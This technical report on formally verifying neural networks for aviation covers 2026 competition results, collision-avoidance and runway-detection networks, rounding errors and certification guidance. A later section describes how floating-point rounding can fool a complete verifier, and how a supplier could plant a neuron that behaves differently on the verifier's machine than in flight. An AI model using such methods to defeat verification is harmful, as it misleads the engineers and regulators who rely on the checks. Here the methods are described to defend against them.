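α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94 per cent) in the main part of the 2026 competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. The organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and none from vibecheck. Claude Code wrote vibecheck, mostly with the Opus 4.8 model. The tool uses zonotopes, star sets, adjustable slopes and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics chips. Established methods are evidently understood well enough for a coding agent to assemble a competitive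 verifier in two months.

The overall figure of 94 per cent depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them, 1,080, concern networks with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. Most of the 209 problems it left open concern images:

| Problem set | Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
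| Sentence classification | One hidden layer | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | Two or three layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| CORA (small images) | Seven layers of 250 neurons | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 152 |
| Certified training | Convolutional networks | not listed | 60 | 38 |
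| VGG-16 | Convolutional network | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters does not determine difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16 but left 77 problems open on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. However, there were only 18 VGG-16 problems, and they range from letting a single pixel change to letting all 150,528 input values change. Changing only a few pixels leaves most neurons stable, so solving such a problem is weak evidence that a verifier can handle a network whose whole input can vary.

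The transformers are very small, and their designers made them easier to verify by replacing one kind of internal scaling with another. The transformers classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the properties allow each pixel to change by only one brightness step. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. The competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets, so its perfect score here needs checking.

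Another problem set is closer to what a runway detector does. It tests whether at least one predicted box from a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector, still identifies the same object when the image changes slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties, but the images are only 52 by 52 pixels, and the designers replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network. Another set uses traffic-sign classifiers with weights restricted to +1 and −1. No tool proved any property in that set, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems.

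The certified-training problems come from the six MTL-IBP networks described earlier. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of their 60,000 properties, about 5 per cent. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

| Images and perturbation | Timeouts, normal width | Timeouts, wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
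| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

The wider network caused many more timeouts at 2/255 but not at 8/255. Training for larger perturbations probably leaves fewer unstable neurons, though it also lowers accuracy, as described in the previous section. Size therefore matters among similar networks, but training can largely offset its effect.

### Proving a network in parts

Dividing a network into parts could avoid some of the growth. Suppose each half of a network has 20 unstable neurons. Checking the halves together could involve up to 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion, but checking them separately would involve at most about two million. An engineer would prove that the first half always produces activations in some set S, and that the second half gives an acceptable output for everything in S. Together, these proofs show that the whole network's output is acceptable. *Compositional Neural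 Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, which is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

A suitable S is hard to find. A simple shape, such as a box, will include combinations of activations that no permitted image produces. The second half may give a bad output for one of those, and the proof then fails even though the property is true. A more precise S makes the second proof easier but the first one harder.

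Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, verify only the last few layers of a network. They studied an Audi network that takes a camera image of the road and calculates where the car should go next, and they wanted to show that it never steers far left when the road bends right. No one can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a small classifier to recognise such roads from the activations in one of the network's last layers. They then checked whether any activations in that layer could make the classifier detect a right-hand bend while the network steered far left. This check covers only the classifier and the last few layers, however large the rest of the network is.

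The verifier still needs a set of possible activations. Bounds calculated from all possible images are sound, but they allow for images without texture, which no camera would record on a road. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images. In some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons, because the separate ranges were too loose. During driving, a monitor has to raise a warning whenever an activation falls outside the recorded set, because the proof does not cover it.

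They used this method to prove that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there, and suspect the network itself is the main reason. The classifier did little better than chance at detecting some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane. The last layers had probably discarded that information because choosing a path did not require it.

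The proof also assumes that the classifier detects every right-hand bend. If it misses one, the proof doesn't cover the network's behaviour on that image, and the monitor may not flag the image as unusual. Cheng and colleagues therefore offer a weaker, statistical guarantee that holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it. Engineers have to estimate γ by testing. By the 3/n rule, showing that γ is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 independent images without a miss, the same number needed to test a runway detector directly against its ceiling of 10⁻⁴.

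## How far have proofs got on aircraft networks?

α,β-CROWN settled every aircraft problem in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report either a proof or a counterexample for all 494 of them:

| Aircraft network | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, original ten properties | about 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 |
| ACAS Xu, "isomorphic" set | not listed | not listed | 100 s | 46 | 4 |
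| ACAS Xu, "monotonic" set | not listed | not listed | 100 s | 0 | 50 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 30 s | 68 | 12 |
| Collins Aerospace component life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | about 350 s | 45 | 17 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 59 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace image network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 hour | 0 | 6 |

Nearly all the proofs concern networks with few inputs, or properties that let only a few inputs vary. The image network, which comes closest to what a landing camera needs, has no proofs.

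### Collision avoidance

Reluplex took 110 hours to prove the first ACAS Xu property on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, PyRAT proved it on all 45 in a little over a minute, not counting startup time. Much of this gain probably comes from hardware. One of these proofs took PyRAT 76 seconds on CPUs in 2025 and about two seconds on a GPU in 2026.

The two newer ACAS Xu sets use an extended specification language that can describe several networks, or several runs of one network, in a single property. Monotonicity properties need this because they compare two runs. One might require, for example, that the score for "clear of conflict" never get worse as the intruder moves farther away. All 50 properties in the monotonic set are false. It is unclear how much these failures matter, because Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the set. The original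 lookup table may not be monotonic either, and counterexamples can be harmless, as those to property 2 were in the Reluplex study.

It would be more useful to prove that the aircraft never collide. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) proved this for networks inspired by ACAS X. Verifiers such as Reluplex first bound the network's outputs to find what advice it could give in each situation. A second program then calculates every position the aircraft could reach by following that advice, checks what the network could advise there, and repeats this until the encounter ends. If no possible sequence ends in a collision, the system is safe.

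This worked for networks that advise turns and for networks that advise climbs or descents, but the result depends on limits on how the aircraft move. Suppose an intruder is 30 seconds away and the network advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. If the aircraft always starts climbing within 5 seconds, it gains at least 625 feet. If the proof must allow for a 20-second delay, the guaranteed gain is only 250 feet. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed their limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. They showed that developers can restore the guarantee by adjusting the penalties that determine which advice the system gives, for instance by lowering the penalty for issuing an alert.

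By 2019, tools could check a property quickly, but engineers still had to find properties that would ensure safe operation. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) derives such properties from "safeable" regions, in which an advisory still leaves a way to avoid a collision later. The boundaries of these regions are curved, so the paper approximates them with straight lines that a verifier can handle.

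The drone controller also comes with a property about motion, which is that a number V should fall as the drone settles into stable flight. The controller's designers trained a second network to compute V, and each problem checks the property over a range of values of V. Although the network has only 275 parameters, only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of these properties. The proofs do not cover a real drone directly, because the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them.

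### Component life

Airlines could use the estimates from Collins Aerospace's component-life networks to schedule maintenance, and Collins suggests that pilots could also use them to check the aircraft's state during flight. The competition includes three of these networks and 62 properties. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62. One of the seven, nnenum, ran without a graphics chip.

These networks are up to 20 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but the properties are fairly easy to check, partly because the robustness properties fix nearly all the inputs. Their architecture is also simple, with only convolutional and fully connected layers and ReLU activations.

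In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues reported 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples for the same networks, compared with 45 and 17 in 2026. The totals probably differ because a program generates many of the properties around randomly chosen test points. In both years more than a quarter of the properties were false. Some of these failures may be harmless; for example, the estimated life perhaps ought to change if a sensor reading changes by 40 per cent. It would be more worrying if the network predicted a longer life as readings indicated more wear, but the published totals do not separate the kinds of property.

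Collins contributed these problems with certification in mind. A manufacturer has to show that a trained network has no unintended functions, which is hard when nobody can trace its weights to requirements. In April 2023, Collins and the European regulator EASA published a joint report on using proofs for certification, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*. EASA's involvement suggests that it takes such proofs seriously, but doesn't mean it has accepted them as sufficient evidence for any particular aircraft.

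### The Collins image network

The Collins image network has convolutional and residual layers, squares some of its activations, and uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small fraction instead of setting them to zero.

Squaring creates a difficulty that ReLU networks do not have, because a square stays curved however often the verifier splits its range, whereas a single split makes a ReLU linear. Over a range from l to u, the straight line joining the ends of the curve lies up to (u − l)²/4 above it. This gap is 1 for a range from −1 to 1. Halving the range reduces it to 0.25, and further splits can make it as small as necessary but never zero.

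The problem set contains six properties, with a total of six hours to check them. The results for the two most recent competitions are:

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 counterexamples | 6 counterexamples |
| PyRAT | 6 counterexamples | 6 counterexamples |
| vibecheck | did not compete | 6 counterexamples |
| n2v | did not compete | 6 counterexamples |
| NNV | no results | 2 counterexamples |

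No tool proved a property in either year, because all six properties are false. In 2025 the organisers ran the network on each counterexample and confirmed that the output violated the property, with no tolerance for rounding.

The properties tested were false, so no tool could have proved them, and the lack of proofs doesn't mean that verifiers can prove nothing about a network of this size. α,β-CROWN earned its perfect score by finding counterexamples, which is much easier than proving that none exist, so the score isn't evidence that verifiers can handle full-size images.

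Several of the competing tools begin by searching for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. The tool runs the network on an allowed image.
2. It uses the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the property, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.
3. If a pixel has moved outside its permitted range, the tool moves it back to the nearest permitted value.
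4. It repeats these steps until it finds a violation or runs out of time.

Each round takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, and the tool never has to bound any neuron's value. PyRAT found all six counterexamples in 2025 without a graphics chip.

Having many inputs also makes violations more likely, because small changes add up. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 1.2 million pixel values, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001. If every pixel changes by one brightness step (1/255) in the most harmful direction, the output moves by 1.2 million × 0.001/255, or about 4.7. With only 784 pixels, as in a handwritten-digit image, it would move by about 0.003. A real network is more complicated than a single sum and has different weights after training, but the same effect makes a network that takes large images vulnerable to changes a person would not notice.

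NNV's two counterexamples may be more informative than the others. NNV first tests a fixed number of simulated inputs and attempts a proof only if none violates the property. If it found its two counterexamples this way, violations must be fairly common among the images those properties allow. A gradient search, by contrast, can find a violation that random noise would almost never produce.

Neither competition report explains what the six properties require or how much the image may change. A violation might mean that the network misses an important object, or only that its confidence falls slightly below a threshold. An aircraft builder can therefore learn very little from the six results about whether the network is safe to use.

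A more informative test would reduce the permitted change until gradient searches stopped finding violations, and then have verifiers attempt proofs. The designers of several other image problem sets already remove most or all properties with known counterexamples. Without such a test, the competition gives no direct evidence whether a verifier could prove a true property of the Collins network. The memory calculation for a zonotope with 1.2 million independent inputs suggests that such a proof would be difficult if every pixel could vary.

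### What a change of one brightness step covers

Even if a verifier could prove that a landing camera's network is robust to small changes in every pixel, the proof would mainly cover sensor noise, because the conditions that worry pilots change the image much more.

Haze, for example, blocks some of the light from each part of the scene and adds light of its own. Suppose it replaces a tenth of the light with a pale grey of brightness 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. A dark patch of brightness 0.1 then rises to 0.17, a change of about 18/255. A proof for ε = 1/255 would cover this patch only if the haze replaced less than about 0.6 per cent of the light.

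Movement causes even larger changes. If the view shifts by one pixel, a pixel that showed dark asphalt may now show a white marking, and its brightness may jump 153 steps, from 0.3 to 0.9. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels more than two metres between images if its camera takes 30 a second. The proof for one image will therefore usually not cover the next, even in perfect weather. Adding more sample images does not solve this, because gaps remain between them.

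Increasing ε until it covers haze or movement does not work either. If every pixel can change independently by 153 steps, the input set includes images where the runway has disappeared. The network should not give the same answer for those, so the property would be false.

Engineers can instead describe the change directly. If x₀ is the original image and h is the share of light that the haze replaces, the new image is

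x(h) = (1 − h)x₀ + 0.8h.

All the pixels now depend on a single number, h. The formula is linear in h, so a verifier can add it to the front of the network as an extra layer and represent the input set exactly with one error term. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can also split the range of h into a thousand pieces, which would be infeasible with a million independent pixels.

This works only for changes that somebody can write as a formula. Real fog hides the far end of a runway more than the near end, so a formula for fog would need the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Snow, glare on a wet surface and the layout of an unfamiliar airport are much harder to describe with a formula.

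### Calculating the view from a camera position

Engineers can use a detailed three-dimensional model of a scene to calculate what a camera would see from each position. The MetaRoom problem set does this for indoor objects, using a dense cloud of measured points. The camera moves slightly forwards or backwards, or rotates, and the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during the movement set the limits for that pixel. The task is to determine whether the network still recognises the object in all images within those limits.

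α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in 2026 and refuted six. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the images are only 32 by 56 pixels and the movements are tiny. One example given by Ladner and colleagues is a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, and another is a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. At that rate, covering one metre of forward movement would take 50,000 separate proofs. A runway a kilometre away changes much less per metre than an object across a room, so a landing system might manage with far fewer, but it would also have to cover other directions and rotations.

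The movements probably have to be so small because the method records a separate range for each pixel. As the camera moves, the edge of an object crosses many pixels in a particular order. The separate ranges don't capture that order, so they also include images in which the edge is broken into scattered dots. The verifier has to prove the property for those images too, although no camera position would produce them.

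### Using a network to generate the images

A second neural network can learn to generate the camera's view. Engineers connect this generator to the network they want to verify and treat the two as one larger network. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, and a few numbers that control other features of the scene.

The taxiing problems in the competition use this method. The controller uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway at a steady speed. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The controller comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which used the same generator method to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway.

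Arjomandbigdeli and Bak, who designed the taxiing problems, wanted to replace the network with simple formulas. They divided the possible positions and headings into regions and chose a linear formula for each, with a margin of error. In one region, the formula might be that the steering command equals −0.7p − 0.4θ, give or take 0.5, where p is the distance from the centre line and θ is the heading error. If a verifier proves that the network's output always stays within that margin, engineers can calculate the aircraft's path from the formula, which is much easier than working with the network.

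Nine of the competing tools settled all 60 problems in 2026, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. One of the nine, SobolBox, only tests inputs and cannot give a real proof. SuperSimple, which never splits the problem, proved only 14. The full verifiers could succeed by dividing the inputs into smaller and smaller ranges, which is practical with four inputs. The counterexample may show only that the margin for one region was too narrow, not that the controller is unsafe.

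A generator can also make much larger networks practical to verify. Another problem set uses generators that draw a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. The combined networks have five inputs and between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and the largest is bigger than the stock Keypoint R-CNN. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools settled all 21 problems in 2025. Evidently, a large number of parameters need not prevent verification when only a few inputs vary over small ranges.

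### What the generator leaves out

A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover snow if the generator never produces it. In the taxiing problems, two numbers have to represent shadows, clouds, the condition of the surface and everything else about the scene except the aircraft's position and heading. Restricting the range of these numbers leaves out still more. If a generator learned to use values from −1 to 1 for each number, a proof for −0.8 to 0.8 would omit 36 per cent of the possible combinations.

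The generator can also produce the wrong scene. The road problems give an idea of how often this might happen. In these problems, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires the two distances to agree within a small margin. In 2025, 12 of the 21 properties were false. A counterexample does not show which network was wrong. If it was the generator, a proof about a vehicle 20 metres ahead could apply to images of one 25 metres ahead instead.

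Engineers can test a generator against real photographs. For each photograph, they search for the inputs that produce the most similar image, then count how many photographs the generator reproduces closely. The paper on the taxiing controller proposes a measure of this kind, called recall. But a high score is statistical evidence about the photographs in the test, so the overall safety argument is no longer purely a proof.

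A close match may not be enough either, because a network can react to differences people cannot see. Suppose every real image differs from some generated image by at most three brightness steps per pixel. A verifier could cover the real images by letting each generated pixel vary by three steps, but that would make every pixel an independent input again and remove the generator's main advantage.

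A generator has less to get wrong when it only changes an existing photograph. The Marabou team has contributed problems in which a generator slants a handwritten digit by varying amounts and a classifier must still recognise it. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 properties in 2026 and refuted the other eight. For a landing camera, a similar generator could add fog or rain to real photographs. Proofs using it would cover different weather, but only for the scenes in those photographs.

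### The distance to a runway detector

Kouvaros and colleagues have studied aircraft systems more directly. In 2021 they used the Venus verifier to analyse two neural network systems developed by Boeing, and in 2023 they examined networks that find key points in an image so that a landing aircraft can calculate its position and orientation.

For such a system, verifying the points jointly can prove a much tighter limit on the position error than verifying each point separately, because it can take into account how the errors at different points are related. Suppose a runway is 45 metres wide and appears 30 pixels wide to a camera 1,500 metres away. If a verifier shows only that each edge may be wrong by one pixel, the apparent width could be anything from 28 to 32 pixels, and the calculated distance anything from about 1,406 to 1,607 metres. If the verifier can also show that both edges always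 shift in the same direction by the same amount, the width stays at 30 pixels and the calculated distance is correct.

The detectors that companies want to fly are still much larger than the aircraft networks in the competition. The stock version of Keypoint R-CNN, which Xwing started from, has about 33 times as many parameters as the Collins image network and almost 300 times as many as the taxiing controller with its generator. The largest road network has more parameters than Keypoint R-CNN, but the generated images in that problem set are at most 64 by 64 pixels. A 640 by 640 image has 100 times as many pixels, and a generator would have to produce all of them accurately enough for a proof to apply to real images.

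Keypoint R-CNN also works differently from most networks in the competition. It first proposes many boxes that might contain an object, discards those that overlap too much, and examines the contents of the rest, so the image determines which parts of it the later layers process. A verifier has to consider every selection of boxes that the permitted images could produce, and some tools do not support this kind of step. Agate, a new entry in 2026, could not handle operations whose output size depends on the input, for example. The competition's simplified YOLO detector avoids the difficulty because the properties to be verified concern the network's raw outputs, before any software selects the final boxes.

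## Is access to the network's internals the obstacle?

A verification tool's need for access to a network's internals does not imply that the tool cannot scale. Durand and colleagues made this inference when they wrote that the six tools they reviewed need knowledge of a model's activations or architecture "and are thus not scalable". They are right that the tools need this knowledge, and published proofs cover only networks much smaller than a runway detector like Xwing's.

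Anyone who has a network's weights can also run the network, so access to the internals adds methods without ruling out any black-box ones. Exact verification can take exponentially long, but some of the other added methods are not slow. DeepHunter read the activations of ResNet-50 throughout a 24-hour search, and Scepter computed DeepPoly's bounds for VGG-16. Levy and Perl, who favour black-box testing, list the amount of computation exact verification needs and its need for access as separate weaknesses.

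### What a tool loses without access

Access to the network's internals often makes a search for failures faster. A gradient search can use the weights to calculate the effect of every pixel on the output at once. Without the weights, the simplest method is to change one pixel, run the network, and repeat for every pixel. For the Collins image network, which has 1.2 million inputs, this would take more than three hours per step at 10 milliseconds a run. More advanced black-box searches need fewer runs but give only a rough estimate of the best direction in which to change the image.

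According to Ladner and colleagues, the black-box tool SobolBox settled 559 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since SobolBox entered only 11 of the 24 problem sets. Its answers included 355 counterexamples, which are as good as any other tool's, and 204 "holds" verdicts, which are not proofs.

SobolBox builds its output range from outputs found by its search, so this range lies inside the true one. For example, the two-neuron network's output can reach 2, but if the search found no output above 1.9, SobolBox would wrongly report that the output never exceeds 1.95.

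SobolBox also has a size limit, because the formula that spreads out its test points works for at most 21,201 inputs, about the number of values in an 84 by 84 pixel colour image. The Collins image network has more than 50 times as many inputs, so SobolBox cannot run on it, but α,β-CROWN settled all six of that network's properties.

### Who has the weights

A company that trains its own detector already has the weights. Durand and colleagues want applicants to keep at least the architecture, settings and weights needed to rebuild the model, along with the data set used for certification. They also use these records to check that the program installed on the aircraft matches the trained model. They recommend keeping the same records for pre-trained open-source models, and Xwing's detector began as one. Their framework treats the model as a black box only when engineers measure its performance.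 Xwing could have given a verifier the weights by doing little more than exporting a file, provided the verifier could handle the network.

A company that buys a finished network may not have access to its internals. Levy and Perl call the need for access "an insurmountable barrier" for proprietary commercial models, though they are writing about AI regulation in general, not aviation. An avionics manufacturer could face the same problem if a supplier sold it a detector but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

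Lack of access to a network's internals does not seem insurmountable. The supplier could run the verifier itself and pass on the result, though the buyer would have to trust it. Checking a proof certificate like Marabou's still requires access, because the check uses equations built from the weights, but an independent laboratory could do it under a confidentiality agreement. Access is a contractual problem unrelated to the network's size, since a supplier can withhold a network of 300 neurons as easily as one with 59 million parameters.

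A sealed program can also rule out some black-box methods. RoMA needs the network's confidence in every label, but a product might output only its final answer. Bayesian safety validation needs less information, only whether the detector found the runway.

### New layers and new architectures

Durand and colleagues have a better case if "scalable" refers to labour, because a tool that reads a network's architecture might need new work for each architecture.

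The work needed to support a new architecture depends on which of its operations are new, because a verifier needs one rule for each kind of operation. Max pooling, for example, passes on the largest of several activations. If one activation lies between 1 and 4 and another between 2 and 3, the larger of the two lies between 2 and 4. Once a developer has written this rule, it works in every network that uses max pooling. Many new architectures rearrange familiar operations, so the number of rules grows more slowly than the number of architectures. The library behind α,β-CROWN handles convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. All the competition's tools read networks from the same file format, ONNX.

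Verifiers still vary in the kinds of network they support. Bright, from the University of Kent, accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Tools also need tuning. NNV's developers choose different approaches for different problem sets, and Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs none. It came fourth in the main part of the 2026 competition, but the organisers counted 94 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

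Some designers change the network to suit the verifiers. One problem set concerns databases that use a tree of small networks to locate a record, where the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Many verifiers do not support this selection step, so the designers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network does not cover the tree, so an aircraft builder who took this approach would have to use the replacement network in flight for the proof to apply.

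Xwing's detector also has a switch of this kind, in the step that discards overlapping boxes. Suppose one box's score could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 and an overlapping box's anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Either box might survive, and ten such pairs give 1,024 possible selections. It is possible to write a sound rule for this step, but its bounds may be too loose to prove anything. A black-box test runs the program and gets one selection per image.

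### The network analysed and the network flown

Durand and colleagues convert their trained model with tools such as TensorRT, which may store the weights at lower precision. A proof about the original model may therefore not hold for the converted version used in flight.

The conversion can matter a great deal because small changes to the weights can add up. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and the conversion stores each as one of 255 evenly spaced values. Each weight then changes by up to 0.004. If a neuron has 500 inputs, each between 0 and 1, its sum could shift by almost 2. The changes would usually largely cancel out, but a proof about the original weights does not establish that they do.

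Engineers can close this part of the gap by verifying the converted weights. They still have to consider how the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic. Networks commonly use single-precision numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The number 16,777,217 does not fit, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. As a result, the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. A compiler or graphics chip may choose either order.

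Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such differences into wrong answers. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs:

1. They dimmed an image until the verifier only just declared it robust. Dimming it by at most another ten-millionth would have changed the verdict.
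2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer. The correct label was now barely ahead.
3. They made random changes of about two ten-millionths to patches of this image, staying within the permitted range, until rounding errors put a wrong label ahead.

Jia and Rinard tested five of the ways PyTorch can compute a convolution. For each, they found images that the network misclassified, even though the verifier had ruled out such images.

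An aircraft is unlikely to encounter these exact images. A camera with 255 brightness steps cannot record a change of two ten-millionths, and the method works only on images very close to the network's decision boundary. But an ordinary image could fall that close by chance, and a proof is supposed to cover it.

One remedy is to prove that the correct label's score always exceeds the others by more than the largest possible rounding error. For a neuron that adds 1,000 products of size at most 1, that error is about 0.06 in single precision. Actual errors are usually far smaller, so this margin is larger than necessary, and it grows from layer to layer. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc adjustments are inadequate, and that verifiers must account for rounding both in their own calculations and in the deployed program. DeepZ does this for sums that the program computes directly. When Jia and Rinard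 wrote, it was still an open question whether the same technique works well for faster methods such as Winograd convolution, which rearranges the arithmetic and rounds more. They also suggest quantized networks that use integers instead of floating-point numbers. Integers give the same sum in any order, as long as the total fits in the computer's format.

Rounding is more dangerous when someone exploits it. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) constructs networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier calculates. A designer could do something similar with a neuron that computes the sum above. The neuron could output 0 on the verifier's computer and 1 on the aircraft's, and the designer could make the rest of the network give wrong outputs only when that neuron outputs 1. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a neuron, so the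 risk arises when a company accepts a network from a supplier it does not trust. In that case, having the weights is not enough to make the proof reliable.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The competition had the same problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the organisers' machine, and the second allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

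| Tool | "Holds" verdicts accepted, exact check | "Holds" verdicts accepted, with tolerance | Incorrect results, exact check | Incorrect results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

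SobolBox lost 382 of its "holds" verdicts, about a third, when the tolerance was applied. The other tools lost at most 19 each. These losses do not prove that the tools made mistakes, because even a correct verdict can be lost under the tolerance. If an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.9999995, the property holds, but the second scoring would count that maximum as a violation.

The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly, and they run it on a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on how a particular program does the arithmetic.

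These differences between machines are the best technical argument for testing from the outside, because tests on the installed program already include any effect of lower precision or rounding. A company could also combine the two methods by proving a property of the trained network with some margin, then comparing the trained network's outputs with the installed program's on many images. If the differences stay well below the margin, the property probably holds for the installed program too, but that conclusion is statistical, as it is with testing alone.

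### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA's guidance on machine learning covers Level 1 and Level 2 applications, in which a system assists people or works with them. In its roadmap, as Durand and colleagues described it in 2023, the agency did not expect full autonomy before 2035. An autonomous cargo aircraft therefore falls outside this guidance.

The guidance follows a W-shaped process, which EASA developed with the company Daedalean. In the first half, engineers train a model and verify it until it performs well enough. In the second half, they verify its implementation. The process therefore requires separate evidence for the trained network and the installed program, which is sensible because the two can differ substantially.

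Valentin and colleagues, in their 2026 study of a landing system, find three targets for monitoring during flight in EASA's guidance:

| Target | Example of a check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Are the conditions within the operational domain? | None |
| Output | Are the four runway corners geometrically consistent? | None |
| The model's "situation representation" | Has the network detected the features it needs? | Activations |

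The third row depends on what "situation representation" means. Valentin and colleagues take it to mean the features the network computes between input and output. On that reading, a company with a sealed network would struggle to comply. Valentin and colleagues also describe several of the relevant objectives as "anticipated", so the details may change.

EASA's joint report with Collins Aerospace suggests that formal proof could have a role in this process, but a proof of local robustness does not give the failure probability that EASA also wants.

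The FAA's early work took a different direction. By the account of Durand and colleagues, it treated neural networks as black boxes and concentrated on the training data. It proposed two measures. The first, R², is a standard measure of how well a model fits its data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average. The second measure, S², indicates whether the training data adequately cover the range in which the model will operate. Both can be computed without the model's weights. But in 2023 this work covered only a single neuron without an activation function, which is a weighted sum, so it offered little guidance for a runway detector.

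EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, set up a working group on certifying neural networks in coordination with EASA, according to Levy and Perl. Its American counterpart, SAE, had a group called G-34, whose work was still in progress in 2023. The account of the FAA also dates from that year, and both organizations' positions may have changed since.

### Examining a runway network's features

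In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues used the activations of a network that locates runways as evidence for certification, without trying to prove anything about the whole network. They wanted to know whether it relies on features such as edges and painted markings, or on incidental ones such as the colours of a particular simulator. A network that relies on those colours could pass every test in that simulator and fail in flight.

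The network is a vision transformer called DINOv2-S, with about 21 million parameters. Its input is an image that another system has already cropped around the runway. It divides the crop into 256 patches and represents each patch with 384 activations. A small final layer then scores every patch for each of the runway's four corners and averages the patch positions, weighted by these scores. This layer has only about 1,500 weights, too few for much computation, so the activations must already contain the information needed to locate the corners.

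The analysis has three steps:

1. A program finds 512 directions, called atoms, such that it can approximate any patch description z by adding up eight of them in suitable amounts: z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₈d₈. These sums reproduce more than 90 per cent of the variation in the descriptions.
2. The researchers count how often each atom is active in images from four sources, namely the X-Plane simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. They divide the standard deviation of the four rates by their average. Rates of 9, 10, 10 and 11 per cent give 0.07, while rates of 40, 0, 0 and 0 per cent give 1.73. The half of the atoms with the lowest values count as "content" and the rest as "style".
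3. For each atom, they multiply its average strength by the size of its effect on the final layer's scores. The result measures how much the network relies on that atom.

Content atoms made up 82 per cent of the total. The researchers looked at the patches that most strongly activated a selection of these atoms and saw runway markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon.

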